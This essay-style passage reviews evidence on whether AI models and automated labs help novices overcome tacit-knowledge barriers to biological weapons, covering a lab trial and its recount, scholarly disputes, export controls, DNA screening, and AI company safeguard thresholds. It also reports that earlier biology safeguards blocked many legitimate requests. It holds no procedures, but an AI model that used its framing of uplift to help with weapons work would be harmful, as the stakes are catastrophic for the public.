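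The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. But participants had at most 156 hours, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask anyone for help. A post from METR (2026), an AI testing organization where one of the trial's senior researchers works, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. It also notes that many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, since 40 percent of those with access to them never uploaded a picture. But Hong and colleagues found that neither the number of pictures uploaded nor the amount of model use predicted success at cell culture.

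### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The task with the design choice is the only one on which people with models did slightly worse, and it shows how easily one can mistake a shortage of knowledge for a shortage of skill. The choice could be made entirely at a computer, so a language model should have been able to help with it. Sixty of the 77 people with models requested materials, and by the original count 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 people, or 21 percent of the 56, completed the task. Those figures would suggest that the beginners knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

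*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, reexamined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It found that many of the 56 had requested several options, including the correct one, but had then used a wrong one. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong design and another four used the right design with an unsuitable method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of 29 is 41 percent, about double the earlier figure.

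The new count changes the explanation for the failures. Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not finish, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, regardless of their manual skill. Hong and colleagues and Rodriguez and colleagues both found that models often gave wrong advice at this stage. People with access to models submitted their first requests sooner than people without, but their requests were correct about as often.

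Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed during the bench work, whether through lack of skill, poor later advice or running out of time. The 41 percent is also an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would have failed at the bench anyway. They may well have, if the people with workable plans were also more careful.

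If better advice had meant that all 60 started with a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That is 32 percent, compared with 18 percent for the group without AI. This rough estimate is optimistic, for the reason just given, but a gap of that size would have changed how people read the trial.

The reanalysis covers only people who had models, so it can't show whether the internet-only group went wrong at the same point. It is also consistent with one part of the traditional argument, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that a beginner cannot tell good advice from bad, because these beginners spent their laboratory time on bad advice. The objection becomes weaker as the advice improves, since a person who follows correct instructions does not need to recognize wrong ones.

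Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give better advice than those from 2025. The newer models avoid several of the older models' consequential mistakes, and they answer badly worded questions, the kind beginners ask, much better. The researchers infer from this that a future trial could find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but they report no laboratory trial of the newer models, and a beginner with correct advice on a design must still do the bench work.

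Nobody appears to have published such a trial yet. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it. METR proposes repeating the trial about twice a year. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who had seen the 2025 results and expected little change. They predicted that 7 percent of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. But they did not yet have the recount, so they could not know how many of the failures had started with a bad plan.

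## Can AI or automation remove the barrier, and should policy rely on it?

The 2025 laboratory trial measured how much one generation of language models helped beginners, but it couldn't show whether the barrier will last. Some critics argue that models can put the missing know-how into words. Others think an attacker needs less of it than historians supposed, and still others expect machines to do the skilled work.

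### Putting know-how into words

Brent and McKelvey want analysts to stop presuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* explains that they count knowledge as tacit only while people can't easily express it, so it stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They split the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and argue that a model might give guidance on each. They got guidance on a demanding virology procedure from conversations with three models from 2024, and judged that guidance accurate.

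Those conversations add to the evidence from exams that text can convey much expert know-how, but they don't show what a reader could do with it in the laboratory. The definition also settles part of the dispute in advance. If know-how stops being tacit as soon as a model can express it, better models will always shrink the barrier by definition, whether or not beginners get any further in the laboratory.

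Brent and McKelvey also discuss Anders Breivik, a Norwegian terrorist with no real scientific training who learned from the internet how to make a bomb. He had no apprenticeship, and had to choose between alternatives and work through repeated failures. They assert that the chemistry was more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses.

Breivik's case is a counterexample to the claim that a long technical project always needs a teacher. But it is a single case, known because it succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. Breivik also worked with chemicals rather than living material, which very small variations in conditions can spoil, as Sørensen points out in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*. Breivik had no language model, so the case can't show what one would add.

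In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that arguments of this kind define tacit knowledge too narrowly. She accepts that scientists can put some of it into words when they work side by side. But they may also do something essential without being aware of it, and so cannot report it. Such habits pass between colleagues during long periods of shared work, often without either noticing. Other know-how belongs to a laboratory's culture and the way it organizes its work.

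Unconscious skills can't be written down if nobody has noticed them, so a model that learned from text would lack them too. But learners may not all need a mentor to acquire them. People can develop the same habits by trial and error, and many beginners in the 2025 trial managed cell culture without a mentor.

Beyond her objection about bad advice, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even faultless instructions would not give beginners manual skill or the expertise to adjust the work to local conditions. Experts could make better use of the instructions but would still have to test them in the laboratory.

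Her broadest objection is that most assessments are limited to whether AI could help someone design a biological agent, and leave out the later stages of turning that agent into a weapon. Those stages require different skills, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the material. Agents failed partway through the process in both the American and Soviet programs.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project has five independent stages and a group has a 50 percent chance of getting through each one. Its overall chance of success is about 3 percent (0.5 to the fifth power). If AI raises the chance at one stage to 60 percent, the overall chance is still just under 4 percent. If AI raises it to 60 percent at all five, the overall chance is about 8 percent, two and a half times the original. The number of stages is therefore a good reason to expect most attempts to fail, and to doubt alarms about a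 tool that helps with only one stage. It is less reassuring about a general-purpose model, which the group could consult at every stage.

The number of stages also depends on what the attacker wants. TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, a study by the German parliament's technology assessment office, distinguishes technically complex weapons, which would probably come from states, from simpler ones, which are more typical of non-state groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is much stronger for the complex weapons.

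### Weeks of practice or years of judgment

SecureBio's objection to the single label "tacit knowledge" rests on how long each skill takes to learn. Jia and colleagues arrange the skills on a spectrum from routine execution to expert judgment:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
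| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that the simplest form of misuse needs only foundational skills, which many people can acquire. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter the engineering biology competition iGEM each year, and the teenagers who have done simple genetic experiments at home.

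These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, which hardly anyone disputes. They are weaker evidence about a person learning alone, since most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory. The times in the table are also estimates by experienced scientists, who may forget how hard they once found the work. The virologists who made forecasts for the 2025 trial, for example, greatly overestimated how well the beginners would do.

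The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the difficulty to adapting a process to a new place, and Jia and colleagues also rate this ability as slow to learn. They disagree about whether someone could do serious harm without it.

If basic skills are enough to make a biological weapon, a large population has had them for decades and almost nobody has used them for that purpose. In that case, these weapons must have been rare largely because few people with the skills wanted to make them, and AI would matter mainly by helping people who are willing but untrained.

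A trial could help show which skills hold beginners back. Using harmless tasks, researchers could give half of the beginners a plan that experts had checked and let the other half make their own. If most people with checked plans succeeded, the main obstacle would be judgment, which a good enough model might supply. If they still failed, the more likely cause would be a lack of manual skill or local adaptation. The recount of the 2025 trial provides only suggestive evidence, because the people with workable plans had found them on their own.

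*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately in future evaluations. To test recovery, researchers could train people for a few weeks, move them to an unfamiliar laboratory and see whether they could get a harmless procedure working again.

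None of this would show which skills a harmful outcome requires. Only specialists could judge that, and they could not safely publish their full reasoning. Policymakers may therefore have to take part of the answer on trust, which is a good reason to ask several groups of specialists who work independently.

### Letting machines do the work

An attacker might not need to acquire the skill if a machine could supply it. Cloud labs, which OpenAI's researchers mentioned in 2024, are one possible way. TAB finds that these labs already spare customers some manual work. Customers still need to know which methods to use and how the lab operates, but AI could reduce that need too.

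A more ambitious example is AutoDNA, which scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in 2026. Its AI agents take a request in ordinary language, plan a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) reports that people still did a lot of the work in demonstrations of such labs. They built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, with no living cells, and did not test whether novices could do anything dangerous. However, Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a two-armed robot directed by AI agents, which grew living cells about as well as people do by hand.

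AutoDNA moves the need for skill from the person who orders an experiment to the people who run the laboratory. This lowers the barrier for the customer, but it also means there is an operator who can ask who the customer is and refuse the order.

Operators have to look for misuse deliberately, because the checks they already need for other reasons won't find it. AutoDNA tests its instrument code in a simulation first, which can catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the machine. The simulation does not assess whether anyone should run the experiment. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou writes that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and calls for screening experiments before they start. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, says the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan with explicit human authorization.

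A lack of skill hinders people without anyone having to enforce it, whereas customer screening protects only where operators do it properly. One careless operator could undo the efforts of the rest. Screening would also fail if automated laboratories became so cheap and reliable that one person could own and run one without skilled staff. TAB considers that a distant prospect for dangerous agents, because developing such a system is expensive and requires deep expertise in several fields. But Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, notes that laboratories have good reasons to want automation, including safety and reproducible results, and that it could erode tacit barriers as a side effect.

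### Export controls, inspections and screening

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacles to a bioweapons program are acquiring expertise and making the program's parts work together, so governments should make both harder. She favors export controls because they force a covert program to collect equipment from different sources, and that equipment may not be compatible. Getting it to work then takes more research, which exposes gaps in the program's knowledge. She also wants the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, to gain a verification system with on-site inspections. She thinks inspections can help even if they catch no one, because the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum cases suggest that the prospect of an inspection or a police visit can make a program stop work, move its equipment or destroy documents and stocks.

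Both measures suit programs big enough to need specialized equipment or attract inspectors. They would do less about a person working alone, a common worry about AI. Inspections also require governments to agree, so TAB suggests starting with less intrusive steps, such as structured self-reporting and visits by peer reviewers. A United Nations working group on strengthening the convention will meet in Geneva from December 7 to 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*.

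Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks governments to gather evidence before they regulate AI. She proposes that bodies such as the US National Academies or the National Institutes of Health observe scientists who use AI in real experiments, and record where it helps and where they get stuck. This would fill a gap, because the large trial studied only beginners. But such studies are slow. The beginners in that trial spent only eight weeks in the laboratory, yet METR reports that the whole project took its team more than a year. If a government waits for laboratory evidence about each model, newer models will be in use by the time it regulates.

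Jia and colleagues warn biosecurity professionals against relying too heavily on inexperience as protection. Some other measures make sense whoever is right about tacit knowledge, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and the customers who place them. Screening restricts access to a material, so it can stop skilled people as well as unskilled ones. Existing screening is imperfect, and Britain's guidance on it is voluntary. TAB suggests supporting mandatory screening across the European Union, and Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reports the first serious bipartisan bill to require it in the United States.

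Denmark regulates some know-how directly. According to Sørensen, researchers there who develop certain techniques with both peaceful and harmful uses must ask the authorities whether they need a license.

### How AI companies decide

AI companies can't wait for the dispute to end, because they have to choose safeguards each time they release a model. In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models might soon be capable of "novice uplift", letting people with little scientific knowledge make dangerous weapons. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding* that the company's head of safety systems was more worried about people copying threats that experts already understand than about entirely new ones. A month later, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards, according to its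 *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, reached a similar decision that year about Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), so it released the model under stricter safeguards. Anthropic acted because it lacked evidence of safety, which reverses the burden of proof that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants for regulation. The trial later found no detectable benefit from models of about that age, but its margin of error was too wide to show that the precaution had been unnecessary.

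Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1. Anthropic does not think the model has reached CB-2, partly because weaknesses limit its ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment by MCNAIR, explains that CB-2 concerns whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of extremely specialized experts.

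These thresholds roughly follow SecureBio's spectrum. Anthropic no longer treats a user's lack of know-how as sufficient protection against known weapons. For novel weapons, it still relies partly on the scarcity of expert judgment and on its own ability to notice when a model can replace that judgment.

Cautious safeguards can also block legitimate biologists. In August 2026 Anthropic changed its Claude Fable 5 model to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, in order to reduce false alarms, while still barring some work in fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped work the company did not want to prevent.

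### Governments look beyond the novice

According to Sørensen, Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness sees only a limited advantage from AI for people without a professional background in its 2026 assessment of biological threats. Chatbots make things up, so someone who already knows the subject has to check their answers. But the centre expects AI to help competent groups significantly, above all in developing new weapons. Its view of chatbots is based on old evidence, as it cites the 2023 classroom exercise and RAND's 2024 experiment.

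The need for tacit knowledge offers no protection against people who already have it. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university training can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, so they may gain more from AI than complete novices. Sørensen complains that evaluators focus on novices because they are easy to test.

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). EconoTimes counts five cases and notes that Anthropic did not claim the users intended harm. Five cases that one company chose to flag can't show who poses the greatest risk, but trials with novices would have revealed little about any of them, because the users were scientists.

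Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the biological threat, but said that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real-world work.

TAB comes closest to offering a rule for acting under this uncertainty. It concludes that the evidence doesn't settle whether AI could substantially lower the barriers, though this currently looks unlikely for people with little or no specialist knowledge. It still advises considering further precautions now, because the possible consequences are extreme and nobody can reliably predict how the technology will change. One of its options is an "if-then" strategy, in which a multidisciplinary expert panel would keep reassessing the risk and the government would tighten or relax its measures in response.
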